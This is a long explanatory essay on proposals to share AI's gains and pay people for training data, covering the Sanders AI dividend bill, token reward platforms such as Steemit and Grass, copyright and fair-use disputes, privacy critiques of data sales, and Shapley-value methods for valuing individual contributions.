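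Some of the cost would also fall on the people the dividend is meant to help. Axios notes that pension funds and retirement accounts hold shares in these companies, so Americans with savings in them would lose some of those savings to pay for their own cheques. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) argues that AI is already benefiting most Americans, citing a report on retirement savings. But people own very different amounts of stock. People with no shares would only gain, a worker with $2,000 in AI shares would lose about $1,000 once and could get it back in a year or more of dividends, and an investor with $2 million would lose $1 million.

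### When the shares fall

The $7 trillion figure dates from June. A fund made up almost entirely of AI shares would lose value whenever investors lost confidence in the industry. If the Sanders fund fell by a quarter, to $5.25 trillion, a 5% payout would be about $770 a person instead of just over $1,000. The bill would soften the effect of a sudden fall by basing the payout on the fund's average value over the year.

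Sanders's office answered the worry about falling prices by saying that the companies would bear the losses, "not the federal government". The Treasury would get the shares for nothing, so it would lose no money it had paid in. But a half-owner bears half the losses, which could shrink the cheques people had come to rely on. The bill's ban on bailouts would stop the fund from propping up failing companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money.

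Alaska's dividend varies from year to year. The bill's findings list payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A household could treat such a payment as a bonus but couldn't safely rely on it for rent. OpenAI's version would be steadier because it would spread its investments across the economy, though it would gain less if AI companies outgrew the rest of the economy.

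### The government as shareholder

Schneier thinks there are better ways to share the gains from AI than the government owning stock in AI companies. He and Nathan Sanders argued in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that public ownership would make the government want these companies to grow, giving it a reason to relax regulation, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI where it does harm. They point to Norway's wealth fund, whose large stakes in oil companies don't seem to have made those companies greener.

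In OpenAI's case, the risk is that officials would decide whether a new model is safe to release while the government held billions of dollars of the company's shares.

Bernie Sanders tried to prevent this by having the bill require the fund's representatives on company boards to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as the company's solvency, even at the expense of profit. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, warns that government directors with the same goals would sit on the boards of rival companies, and that the bill's ban on coordinating them would be hard to enforce.

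Nathan Sanders and Schneier expect public shareholders to chase value like any others, whereas the American Action Forum expects them to follow a common political agenda. Whichever is right, the bill's two aims conflict. The senator wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no", but if the directors used that power to slow the spread of AI and protect jobs, the companies would probably earn less and everyone's dividend would shrink.

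Oversight is another difficulty. The Cato Institute estimates that the Trump administration already holds stakes in about 20 companies. When the government bought shares during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel, but Fortune (2026) found no comparable oversight of today's holdings. The Sanders bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public ownership, arguing that critics overlook its civic benefits.

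Nathan Sanders and Schneier would raise the money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on the energy that data centres use, and would give the public influence separately, by having governments build their own models. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions trained on appropriately licensed data. A government that depends on AI taxes would still gain from the industry's growth, but it would have no particular company's share price to protect.

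### Payments that stop at the border

The Sanders bill describes AI as the product of "humanity's collective intelligence" but would pay only people in the United States. Readers of Schneier's blog objected to this kind of limit in 2023. One joked that he couldn't query ChatGPT in Dutch if it had taken only Americans' work. Schneier and Raghavan had already suggested in their essay that each country could charge its own fee on AI used within its borders, much as countries charge sales taxes on foreign companies' products.

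This works for a fee on use, because any number of countries can charge one. But the fee pays people according to where customers are, not where the data came from, so a poor country whose people have written a lot online but buy few AI subscriptions would raise very little. Other countries can't copy the Sanders plan in this way. If the United States took half of OpenAI and France took the other half, the company's investors would be left with nothing.

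Countries with successful companies of their own have other options, but most countries have no such companies to tax. In South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips for AI, the presidential policy chief Kim Yong-beom suggested paying a "citizen dividend" from the industry's excess profits, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Vincent thinks a single global fund would be morally attractive, but that it is more realistic for national funds to set aside part of their revenue for shared purposes. The $1 billion of tax in his example is about $3 for each American, or 12 cents for each person in the world. With sums this small, paying for something like Wikipedia or free scientific journals would probably do more good than sending out cheques.

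### Whether the payment is about data

Alaska can split its oil dividend equally without wronging anyone because nobody made the oil. People wrote the articles and answers in a training set, though, and a reporter who spent thirty years on her articles may ask why a stranger should get the same payment for them.

Supporters can reply that the dividend needn't be her only payment. Schneier and Raghavan intended copyright to still apply when a model reproduces protected work, and a government could collect a dividend while newspapers kept selling licences. The dividend would then cover the value that comes from the mass of material and can't be attributed to anyone through a licence.

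The reply is stronger for some proposals than for others, because they differ in whether a company's use of data affects what it owes.

| Proposal | When a company contributes | Effect of licensing all its data |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dividend | It generates output with a model trained on public data | It owes nothing if it used no public data |
| Sanders bill | It earns over $200 million a year from AI | None |
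| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Undecided; in the Trump talks, it donates shares | None |
| Vincent's tax | It earns rents from a powerful system | Its tax falls close to zero |

Sanders justifies his tax by pointing to data, but the amount a company owes doesn't depend on the data it used. A chip maker that has never trained a model would hand over half its shares, and so would a developer that had paid for every word it trained on. A justification based on AI's wealth in general would fit better, and the industry's leaders usually make the case that way. Altman talks about a stake in growth, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, as quoted by Roll Call, wants income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

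If a dividend is justified by people's data contributions, a Kenyan annotator or a Danish reporter has as good a claim to it as an American, and the case for it weakens as developers license more of the data they use. A dividend justified by lost jobs or concentrated wealth would still make sense if developers paid for all their data, but it would not be payment for contributing to AI training.

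## The case for token rewards

A website can pay its users in its own tokens without the law, tax and payment agency that an equal dividend needs. Most such sites run on a blockchain, a public record of payments that many computers maintain together, so no bank has to handle the transfers. The longest-running example is Steemit, a site much like Reddit that opened in 2016 and pays people in a token called STEEM for writing posts and voting on other people's.

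Supporters first argue that tokens make very small payments possible. Nobody sends two cents by bank transfer, because the fee would be larger than the payment, but tokens can move in amounts that small. The Steem white paper (2017) adds that readers dislike having to decide whether an article is worth two cents. Steemit's readers therefore click a vote button instead of paying, and the software works out the payment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) supports the white paper's point about readers. It reports that cryptocurrencies made small payments cheaper, but people still didn't take to them because the problem was having to decide to pay.

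Steem's developers also wanted contributors to own part of what they helped build. They compared the site to a start-up that gives shares for work as well as cash. The Anthropic memo on data equity had a similar aim, but its plan depended on a company giving up some of its shares, whereas anyone can issue a token.

Users then decide what deserves payment, rather than the company. Mercor pays for what its clients order, but on a token platform one community could reward poets and another comedians without convincing a company that their work would sell.

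### How Steemit divides its tokens

The Steem software creates new tokens continuously. After December 2016 it added 9.5% a year to the supply, a rate that was due to fall to 0.95% over about twenty years, according to *The Updated Steem White Paper*. Three-quarters of the new tokens went into a pool for authors and voters. People who had locked up their tokens received 15%, and those whose computers ran the blockchain received 10%. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) put the pool at about 53,800 STEEM a day in August 2018, or roughly $135,000 at the exchange rate it used.

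A post's share of the pool depends on the votes it collects in its first seven days. Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, which is the tokens she has locked up and can withdraw only in thirteen weekly instalments. Each vote also uses up some of her voting strength, which recovers by 20% a day, so voting often makes each vote count for less.

Weighting votes by stake protects Steemit against fake accounts. Where every account has one vote, a person with 1,000 fake accounts has 1,000 votes. On Steemit she would have to divide the same tokens among them, so she would gain no voting power. Steem's developers also expected people with a lot of money locked up in the site to vote for whatever made it more valuable. *Token weighted crowdsourcing* (2018) describes other projects that adopted the principle, including Civil, which used it to pick out good news sources.

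Until 27 August 2019, a post's author received 75% of its payout and the people who had voted for it shared the other 25%. That day Steemit changed the split to 50/50, as its team announced in *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING*. The same upgrade moved a tenth of all new tokens from the pool to a fund for developing the software, according to *Steem Hardfork 21*, a post by two of the site's users. Together, the two changes cut authors' share of all new tokens from about 56% to just under a third.

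### What half the votes can buy

Suppose the pool is 10,000 tokens a day and one account has half of the voting stake. If it votes only for its own posts and nobody else votes for them, they get half the votes and 5,000 tokens. The account would collect all 5,000 under either split. The old split would give it 3,750 as the author and 1,250 as the only voter, and the new split would give it 2,500 in each role.

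The change of split did make honest voting less costly. If the same account votes for other people's posts, it keeps only the voters' share, which rose from 1,250 to 2,500 tokens a day in August 2019. The amount it gives up by voting honestly therefore fell from 3,750 tokens a day to 2,500. Some Steemit users hoped that this would persuade large holders to read posts and cast their own votes instead of lending their stake to services that sold votes. Others pointed out that the value of a small holder's vote would only rise from one cent to two.

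An account can be in this position with less than half of all the tokens. If it has a quarter of the stake and two-thirds of the remaining stake never votes, it casts half of the votes.

The rules once benefited large holders much more. Until 20 June 2017, rewards rose with the square of the votes, as the Steemit post *reward curve deep dive* explains. If an account with half the votes had put them all on one post, while the other half was spread evenly over 100 posts, that one post would have earned about 9,900 of the 10,000 tokens. Steemit then made rewards proportional to votes. In 2019 it partly reversed this change, so that posts that would have earned more than 20 STEEM earned more and all the others earned less.

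Steem had two safeguards against self-voting. One was the negative vote, which let other users reduce a payout they thought undeserved. Negative votes used up the same voting strength as positive votes until 2019, when Steemit gave everyone a small separate allowance for them. The other was the self-interest of large holders, since if one of them pocketed the reward pool, users would leave and his own tokens would become worthless.

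The comparison with a chief executive fits very large holders better than middling ones. Suppose 100 million tokens are locked up, all of them vote, and the pool pays out 3.65 million tokens a year. Anyone who votes only for herself then earns 3.65% a year on her stake, whether she owns half of the total or a thousandth. The owner of half has good reason to worry that self-voting will drive other people away and push the price down by more than 3.65%, but the owner of a thousandth can reasonably think that her own votes won't affect the price. Steem's developers recognised this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what suits them individually and all end up worse off. Li and Palanisamy found that by 2018 large holders were lending stake to suspected bots for profit.

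### Who pays for a new token

Suppose a platform has 100 million tokens worth $1 each and issues another 10 million to the people who post on it. If nothing else changes, the same $100 million is spread across 110 million tokens, and each is worth about 91 cents. The people who posted have gained $9.1 million, all of it from the people who already held tokens.

Earlier holders lose nothing if the new posts make the platform more popular and raise its total value to $110 million. Start-ups justify giving shares to their staff in the same way, and Steem's developers were betting on this outcome. But someone has to supply the extra value. Thelwall (2017), in *Can Social News Websites Pay for Content and Curation?*, traced STEEM's price to the founders' first investment, later purchases by users and currency traders, and some advertising. A writer who sells her tokens at once gets her money from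 whoever buys them, and the next day's new tokens then dilute that buyer's holding. This works as long as new money keeps arriving, but if it stops, the newest investors lose most of what they put in. Thelwall called this "an open Ponzi-like characteristic", though he noted that Bitcoin had survived for a long time on the same basic model.

Suppose the platform sells data to AI developers for $10 million and gives $7 million of it to the people who supplied the data. This dilutes nobody's tokens, and the money comes from the AI industry. Whether the platform pays in dollars or uses the $7 million to buy its own tokens on the market and pays in those, contributors receive part of the gains from AI. When a platform pays only in newly issued tokens, value passes from late buyers to people who received or bought tokens early, regardless of what AI companies earn.

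Steemit paid its users, but it couldn't charge AI developers for access to the posts because it keeps them on a public blockchain that anyone can download. Reddit can charge Google for access to its posts, but it pays its users none of the fee.

### Farcaster's tips, tokens and dollars

Farcaster, a social network similar to X that opened to the public in 2023, has no official token. Users can attach a digital wallet to their accounts, and anyone can set up a reward scheme with any token and any rules. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) traced these schemes' payments up to 27 April 2025. The table values each payment at the token's price on the day the user received it.

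| Payment | Who or what decides | Total paid | Median recipient's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips in five different tokens | The person tipping | About $290,000 | $0.02 to $3.89, depending on the token |
| DEGEN rewards | Other users' nominations, collected monthly | $49.6 million | $111 |
| MOXIE rewards | A formula that counts posts, replies and stake | $1.7 million | $1.95 |
| Farcaster's weekly rewards | A secret formula based on engagement | $518,000 | $1.00 |

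Outside developers ran the DEGEN and MOXIE schemes. Farcaster pays in USDC, a stablecoin, or token that a company backs with dollars to keep it worth one dollar. Farcaster's weekly payments range from $1 to $300, and it keeps the formula secret to make reward farming harder. Tipping continued throughout, but the other three schemes mostly ran one after another. DEGEN's rewards ended in the summer of 2024, MOXIE's began that August, and Farcaster's started in February 2025.

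DEGEN paid out almost a hundred times as much as Farcaster did in dollars. DEGEN's creators could issue the tokens themselves, and users who kept theirs took the risk that the price would fall. Farcaster needed dollars, and had raised $150 million from investors in 2024. None of these schemes paid people for AI training data, but they show that a platform can pay out much more in a currency it issues itself.

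### Tokens for AI training data

Four of the newer projects that Allen and colleagues describe sell to AI developers, so they could in principle pay contributors with the developers' money.

| Project | What the user supplies | How the project checks or scores it | How buyers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vana | Personal data exported from services such as Reddit and Spotify, or health records | Software processes it inside secure hardware | By buying and destroying tokens |
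| Grass | A spare internet connection | Time online and traffic carried | Through contracts with the Grass Foundation |
| Hivemapper | Street pictures from a dashboard camera | How new, unusual and sought-after they are | By subscription or per map tile |
| Ocean Protocol | A dataset | Buyers can run software on it without taking a copy | In tokens, at a fixed or automatically adjusted price |

Vana also uses cryptographic proofs, according to the survey *SoK* (2024). Such tools can show that a file came from a particular source and hasn't been altered, but they can't show that its contents are true or worth training on. Story Protocol, another project, lets artists register their work with a price and automatically collects royalties when developers train on it through the system. If a developer copies the same work from the open web instead, the artist has to rely on copyright law.

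Vana combines access fees with newly issued tokens. Members pool their data, and 80% of the access fees go to the contributors. If a pool with 10,000 members earned $10,000 in fees, each would get 80 cents. Vana also issues new tokens to the pools according to a ranking that it updates every three weeks. Allen and colleagues call these tokens a subsidy on top of the fees. A member can't tell from her balance alone how much of it came from AI developers.

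Public sales figures are hard to find for most of these projects, and Grass is the main exception. Its users install a browser extension that lets Grass collect public web pages through their home connections, and Grass cleans and sells the data. Blockworks' *DePIN Grass raises $10M from Polychain, Tribe Capital* reports that Grass had about 20 corporate customers and 8.5 million monthly users in October 2025, and quotes an investor as saying that the customers included the largest AI labs.

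Blockworks Research's *Grass sells the news* reported in July 2026 that Grass took in $17 million in 2025 and as much again in the first half of 2026. The forecast for all of 2026 was $70 million, which warrants some caution because Grass had projected $12.8 million for the last quarter of 2025 and earned about $10 million. Even if Grass took in $70 million and gave all of it to its 8.5 million users, each would get about $8.

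In July 2026 Grass confirmed that it would pay its next round of rewards in USDC from its revenue, without issuing new tokens. That revenue came from AI developers, but many users felt betrayed because they had expected part of a pool of about 170 million GRASS tokens. Even after the token's price fell by a third that day, the pool was worth about $63 million on paper, almost four times what customers had paid Grass in the previous six months.

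Token holders also complained that Grass hasn't explained how revenue will reach them, even though it says the value of the business belongs to the token. Grass has bought its own tokens on the market only once, for $350,000, a tiny amount compared with the tokens' total value of about $240 million. Shareholders are legally entitled to their part of any dividend a company declares, but the project hasn't spelled out a comparable entitlement for GRASS holders. For now, their share in its growth depends on other people wanting to buy the token.

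Grass's users also don't decide what is worth paying for. The project pays them by a fixed scheme and negotiates with customers itself. This is fairly typical. Allen and colleagues found that on many of these platforms either the operator or the seller sets the price, as on ordinary marketplaces. They thought it was unclear what decentralisation changed besides how payments move. Platforms can also make very small payments in a stablecoin, without having their own token.

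Hivemapper's drivers take new pictures, and Vana's members contribute their own personal data. Grass's users supply only an internet connection, which Grass uses to collect pages that other people wrote. Some websites block visits from data centres to keep scrapers out. The chief technology officer of Wynd, the company that built Grass, said that using ordinary people's browsers could get around some of those blocks, according to Blockworks' *Wynd Network raises $3.5M from Polychain, Tribe and more*. Grass could therefore collect the posts of a blogger who has blocked AI crawlers, and pay the stranger whose home connection it used.

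## The case against paying for data

The blogger whose posts Grass collects through a stranger's home connection gets nothing for them. Many people think she should get nothing, or that paying her would do more harm than good, for different reasons. AI companies and some copyright scholars think training takes nothing from her that the law protects, and that she gets useful services in return. Some economists and advocates of open knowledge think her share would be tiny, and that collecting payments would hurt small developers and close off public collections. Privacy and labour critics think companies do exploit her, and that a small payment would make the exploitation look like a fair sale.

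### Training as learning

In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge in New York to decide a group of authors' lawsuit against it without a trial. OpenAI (2026) argued that it trained its models to find general patterns in language, not to reproduce anyone's sentences. During pretraining, the company tests a model on text it kept out of the training data. A model that had only memorised its training text would do badly on this test, just as a student who had memorised the answers to a practice paper would do badly in the real exam.

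OpenAI also argued that the authors had lost nothing. At most seven in ten million ChatGPT conversations repeated text from their books, usually only a few dozen words. Gregory Leonard, the company's economic expert, compared sales trends for more than 100 of the books with those for books OpenAI hadn't trained on, and found no statistically significant difference. If people use ChatGPT to write books that compete with the authors', OpenAI thinks the authors have no more right to complain than if a human had read their novels and written one.

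Some authors defend fair use. Kang (2026), writing for Authors Alliance in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, says authors need it because they build on existing works themselves. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) argued that copying is fair use if it doesn't communicate an author's expression to a new audience, unless it significantly harms the author's market. He told the judge that courts have applied this principle to new technologies for two decades.

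The sales comparison offers limited reassurance because the plaintiffs include some of America's best-known novelists, and OpenAI itself points out that author reputation drives demand for such books. People who want a stock photograph or a guide to unblocking a sink rarely look for a particular author, so they can switch to AI much more easily. AI also works at a much larger scale than a novelist who learns from other novels and writes perhaps a book a year, because one model can write for a billion people. Judge Chhabria therefore worried about a flood of competing books, although Judge Alsup saw no difference from teaching schoolchildren to write. Models also sometimes memorise their training text, as the Munich court found with German song lyrics.

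Some of the material was not public in the ordinary sense. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. It says it could have got the same books from libraries or used booksellers. Somebody had paid for those copies, however. Sag, who is sympathetic to the companies on most points, accepts that lawful access may matter in some cases.

A victory for OpenAI would settle what copyright requires, but Congress could still tax AI companies. Schneier and Raghavan's AI Dividend would give companies a licence to train and charge them a fee. Developers would still have to pay experts to write new material, such as checklists, because they can't scrape what doesn't exist yet. Publishers could also still sell live access. Government lawyers backing OpenAI make this point in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States*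 (2026), which mentions deals for real-time and paywalled material. The ruling would mainly threaten licences to train on published work, and unions that can bargain only by refusing permission for that training.

### Free services as payment

OpenAI also argues that the public benefits in return. In a statement, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company says that more than a billion people use its models each week, for example to navigate the health system or grow a business. It accuses the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday" at everyone else's expense. Vincent and Hecht describe a more general version of this argument, in which free search, recommendations and chatbots are already a kind of dividend.

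That dividend may be large. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. They estimated that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to American users in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. Among the proposals for an equal public dividend, only the Sanders fund is meant to pay Americans more than that in a year.

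But people receive this benefit as users, whether or not they contributed. Someone who has never posted anything gets the same chatbot as someone whose forum answers helped train it. A translator gets a free tool, but her clients get it too and may use it instead of hiring her. Most products are worth more to their buyers than they cost, and the makers still have to pay their suppliers, including those who also use the product.

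Supporters of an equal public dividend can't use this reply, because their cheques would also ignore who contributed what. They have to argue that free services are worth too little, or that a company shouldn't decide what the public gets. A company can put advertisements in a free service or start charging for it, and Vincent and Hecht doubt that the public would necessarily consider the exchange a good deal. They suggest that a government could count the value of free services towards a dividend and then add cash.

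The free-services argument works best for traces of behaviour, where the exchange is at least direct. A person who types a search gets results immediately, and the company keeps a record of the query. If companies had to pay for those records, they might recover the cost from users. *Andrew Yang's Plan to Pay You for Your Data Doesn't Add Up*, an op-ed from CGO, a research centre at Utah State University, makes a similar point about social media. It predicts "a mess" once users and advertisers have to adjust to the new costs.

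### Tiny shares and large licence fees

Economists who doubt that individual payments make sense start from diminishing returns, as do OpenAI's lawyers, who call any one work "an infinitesimally small part of the whole" and say that negotiating a licence for it would cost far more than it adds. Sag made the practical case in ProMarket in November 2025. He and a colleague had calculated that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. Even then, the text would lack the variety a general model needs. Licensing a few large publishers therefore can't replace the open web.

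Sag doesn't think a collecting body like ASCAP would solve the problem. ASCAP knows which songs people have played, but nobody can reliably trace which documents shaped a chatbot's answer. Sag expects that an equivalent body for AI would have to divide its income equally among everyone who had ever posted anything, and that most shares would cost more to send than they were worth. ASCAP itself doesn't send cheques for less than $100 or bank transfers of less than $1.

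RadicalxChange's *Data Dividends Working Paper* accepts that the value comes from combining many people's data, and concludes that a dividend should be for "our data" rather than "my data". This is a good answer to the claim that contributors are owed nothing. It doesn't help anyone who wants to pay individuals by the item, but a government can spend the dividend on public goods or add it to a payment it already sends. Defenders of publishers reply more narrowly that counting the whole web makes licensing look harder than it is, because professional works need a manageable number of licences and developers can afford them.

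The cost may be manageable for OpenAI but not for smaller developers. The Department of Justice argues that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees, and that most of the money would go to old media companies because they have published so much. For example, licences costing $100 million a year would equal 1% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but ten times the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. A university laboratory has no sales revenue to cover the fees. Companies that own large platforms, such as Google and Meta, would have a further advantage, because their terms of service can give them rights to what their users post.

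Opponents of monopoly disagree about this. In November 2026 the judge in the OpenAI case accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, on OpenAI's side, with the American Library Association and Engine Advocacy, which represents start-ups. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz supported the authors and publishers. So did some AI start-ups, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). Companies like Bria, which advertise their use of licensed data, lose that advantage if their rivals can legally train on everything without paying.

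Free data has produced few leading developers so far, because they also need enormous amounts of computing power. Vincent thinks most AI companies would gain from stricter rules, since they sell text that rivals copy. The Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* gives the example of a large lab about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper model that a competitor trained on its outputs. Rules that prevented this would leave the lab $2 billion better off, even if they also made it pay $3 billion for data. A large lab might therefore agree to pay for data, but the rules wouldn't help a start-up that relies on copying larger labs.

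How much a payment hurts small developers depends mainly on how the law sets it. Lump-sum licences hurt them most, while India's proposed revenue share, Schneier and Raghavan's fee and the Sanders bill would largely spare them.

### Keeping public collections open

Open knowledge projects such as Wikipedia let anyone copy, change and share their work, but an owner who charges for information has to keep out people who haven't paid. Vincent, who supports paying data creators, calls this tension "a really big deal" and thinks the spread of closed sites has already set the open knowledge movement back for a long time.

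Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that within a single year, websites had fully blocked AI crawlers from more than a quarter of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of training data. Some sites have since restricted archives too. In August 2025 Reddit said it would block the Internet Archive, a non-profit that keeps copies of old web pages, from most of its site because AI companies were taking Reddit posts from the copies. Nieman Lab reported in January 2026 that the Guardian and the New York Times had also limited the Archive's access. As a result, historians who have nothing to do with AI may find no copy of a page as it was in 2025.

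Universities face the same conflict internally. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) describes researchers at MIT who want to train models on scholarly work and in-house publishers who hope to sell it for that purpose.

Payment is only partly to blame for this. Developers took most of these pages without paying, and many owners closed their sites in response. Reddit is a clearer case of payment closing an archive, since free copies compete with something it sells. Jia and colleagues expect that paying nothing will also shrink the supply of good data over time, which would hurt researchers and start-ups as well as the large labs.

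Companies can pay for a collection that stays open. Wikimedia Enterprise sells them a convenient feed of Wikipedia articles that everyone can still read and copy for free. Vincent also suggests clearly permitting some organisations, perhaps universities or non-profits, to train on Common Crawl. A tax avoids the problem because nobody has to restrict access to an archive to receive an equal dividend. Commissioned data was never open, so the objection mainly concerns licences, charges for crawlers and unions that withhold what their members have already published.

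### Yang's project and the sale of privacy

Andrew Yang, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination, launched the Data Dividend Project in June 2020. It relied on a new California privacy law that gave people some control over how companies used their personal data. Yang (2020) argued that consumers could use these rights to form a union, set a price together and make technology companies pay it. The project aimed to sign up a million people, according to IAPP's *Yang launches Data Dividend Project*. Yang imagined members receiving $20, $50 or $100 through an app and telling their friends.

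He was thinking mostly of the personal data used in online advertising, but people's conversations with chatbots are at least as private. In early 2021 he and the project filed a brief supporting users who had sued Google over privacy. There is no public sign that the project ever paid a dividend.

The journalist Edward Ongweso attacked the plan in Vice's *Andrew Yang's Data Dividend Isn't Radical, It's Useless*. Paying a million people $100 each would cost $100 million, while Facebook had recently paid a $5 billion fine for mishandling data without changing much. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a data-rights campaigner, told Ongweso that a month of someone's location data shows where they live, how often they go out and whether they smoke, so the buyer doesn't need to pay again the next month. Ongweso thought the payment looked "more like a bribe" than compensation. He also noted that the project promised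 to represent its members but made them give up the right to take disputes to court.

Hayley Tsukayama of the EFF argued in October 2020 that companies would have the most influence over the price of data because they know much more than their users about what it is worth. A few dollars would most tempt the people who need the money most. She expected this to divide society into privacy "haves" and "have-nots", and pointed to AT&T's plan to take $5 to $10 off phone bills for customers who accepted more targeted advertising. The market price also has little to do with the harm a sale can do. Companies were selling lists of 1,000 people with conditions such as depression or anorexia for $79, or about eight cents a person.

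The app Killi strengthens Tsukayama's point about choice. It paid people a few dollars for their data and advertised itself as a way to take back control. The Los Angeles Times' *This company will pay you to share your data* (2020) concluded that Killi seemed more interested in getting users' permission for its clients to use the data however they liked, including data the clients had collected elsewhere, than in giving users control. A user who had taken $3 would find it harder to complain afterwards. The law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy similarly writes in *Paying for Privacy and the Personal Data Economy* that sellers get back "a semblance of control".

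A defender of payment can answer that poorer people already give up their privacy for nothing. Adults may take dangerous or unpleasant jobs for money, so it seems odd to forbid them to sell their shopping history. This answer would be convincing if a sale affected only the seller, but her records also reveal things about her friends and family. Tsukayama also objects to the present arrangement. She wants companies to ask before they use personal data, to use as little as they need, and to face lawsuits if they break the rules. With those protections, a voluntary sale would be much less worrying, because a person who refused to sell would keep her privacy.

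Ongweso would rather tax companies' profits and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska does. This would remove the pressure to sell data but wouldn't fully resolve the worry about consent, because politicians could still tell people who object to AI training that they had already received their share.

The privacy critique applies most strongly to marketplaces such as Verb and Neon, and to token projects that collect people's personal records, such as Vana and Swash. A data union can avoid some of it by bargaining for limits on use, as Freedman recommends. The critique barely applies to a novelist licensing a published book or a lawyer writing a checklist. Forum licences fall in between, since people often write about their health or their marriages on Reddit, whose terms let it license those posts for AI training.

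## Can one person's contribution be measured?

Nobody has calculated the value of one person's data, though critics call a few dollars for it a bribe and developers reply that it was never worth even that much. Equity in proportion to contribution would depend on this figure, as would payments from a union or collecting body based on the value of what each member supplied. Researchers have several ways to estimate it, but the results can differ greatly for the same person.

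### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The simplest method is leave-one-out. The developer trains a model on everyone's data, trains it again without one contributor's data, and credits her with the difference in performance. Another method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The developer adds contributors' data one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each contributor with the average improvement in the model when her data is added.

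Suppose A and B hold identical data worth 60 points of performance, and C holds different data worth 20. A model trained on all three scores 80. Without A's data it still scores 80, because B has the same data. Leave-one-out therefore gives A and B nothing, and gives C 20. The table shows the Shapley calculation, with the points each person adds for each order of adding the data.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
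|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| **Average** | **30** | **30** | **20** |

If the developer pays $100 a point, it pays $2,000 in total under leave-one-out and $8,000 under the Shapley value. Under leave-one-out, it pays nothing for three-quarters of the model's performance, although that performance would disappear if A and B both refused. Nearly everyone whose writing is in a training set is in A's position, because somebody else has usually written something similar.

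The Shapley value has other attractions, according to *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026). The credits add up to the model's whole value, people with equivalent data get equal credit, those who add nothing get nothing, and a person's credits on two separate tasks can be added together. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who helped adapt the Shapley value to training data, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the method was "very principled" and could become the basis for paying data producers.

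### Copying data to collect a larger share

A can cheat the Shapley value by registering a second account with the same data. Three accounts now split the 60 points equally, so A's two accounts collect 40 and B's payment falls from 30 to 20. With ten accounts, A would collect almost 55 points and leave B with about five. The model is no better in either case, so A's gain comes entirely from B's payment.

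A could do this without having made any data. A stranger who downloads C's work and registers it takes half of C's 20 points. Under leave-one-out, the stranger would gain nothing, but C's credit would fall to zero because the model could do without her copy. That gives a developer an easy way to avoid paying. It could have an older model paraphrase C's work, keep the paraphrase in the training set, and truthfully report that removing the original makes hardly any difference.

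A payer can count identical files as one contribution, and developers already remove many duplicates before training. But the payer then has to decide who wrote the original, and lightly reworded copies may still get through. The payer also has to avoid penalizing two reporters who independently covered the same press conference. Checking that every account belongs to a different person would stop one person from opening ten accounts, but that person could still ask nine friends to open one each.

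Sellers can also lie about their costs. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) finds that in a market where sellers report their costs of supplying data to the buyer, paying them their leave-one-out or Shapley values gives them an incentive to misreport. Payment rules from auction theory can remove that incentive. For example, the buyer can pay each chosen seller the highest cost she could have reported and still been chosen. Exaggerating then can't raise her payment and may lose her the sale.

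### The cost of an exact answer

An exact Shapley calculation requires training a model on every combination of contributors' data, including no data at all, which means 2 to the power *n* training runs for *n* contributors. Ten contributors require 1,024 runs, and thirty require more than a billion. Leave-one-out requires only one extra run per contributor, but 100 million contributors would still require 100 million extra runs, and a single run of a developer's largest model may take months.

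Even with unlimited computing power, one person's effect on a model may be too small to detect. Two models trained on the same data differ slightly, because training starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order. Meta's expert witness couldn't distinguish one book's effect from this noise. A developer would have to repeat every training run an enormous number of times to detect the effect of a single forum post.

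Researchers therefore estimate each contribution, for example by sampling some of the possible orders of adding data instead of trying them all. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses 64 random orders and trains a smaller stand-in model instead of the real one. With 100 sources of data, this takes at most 6,400 small training runs, which a large company could manage.

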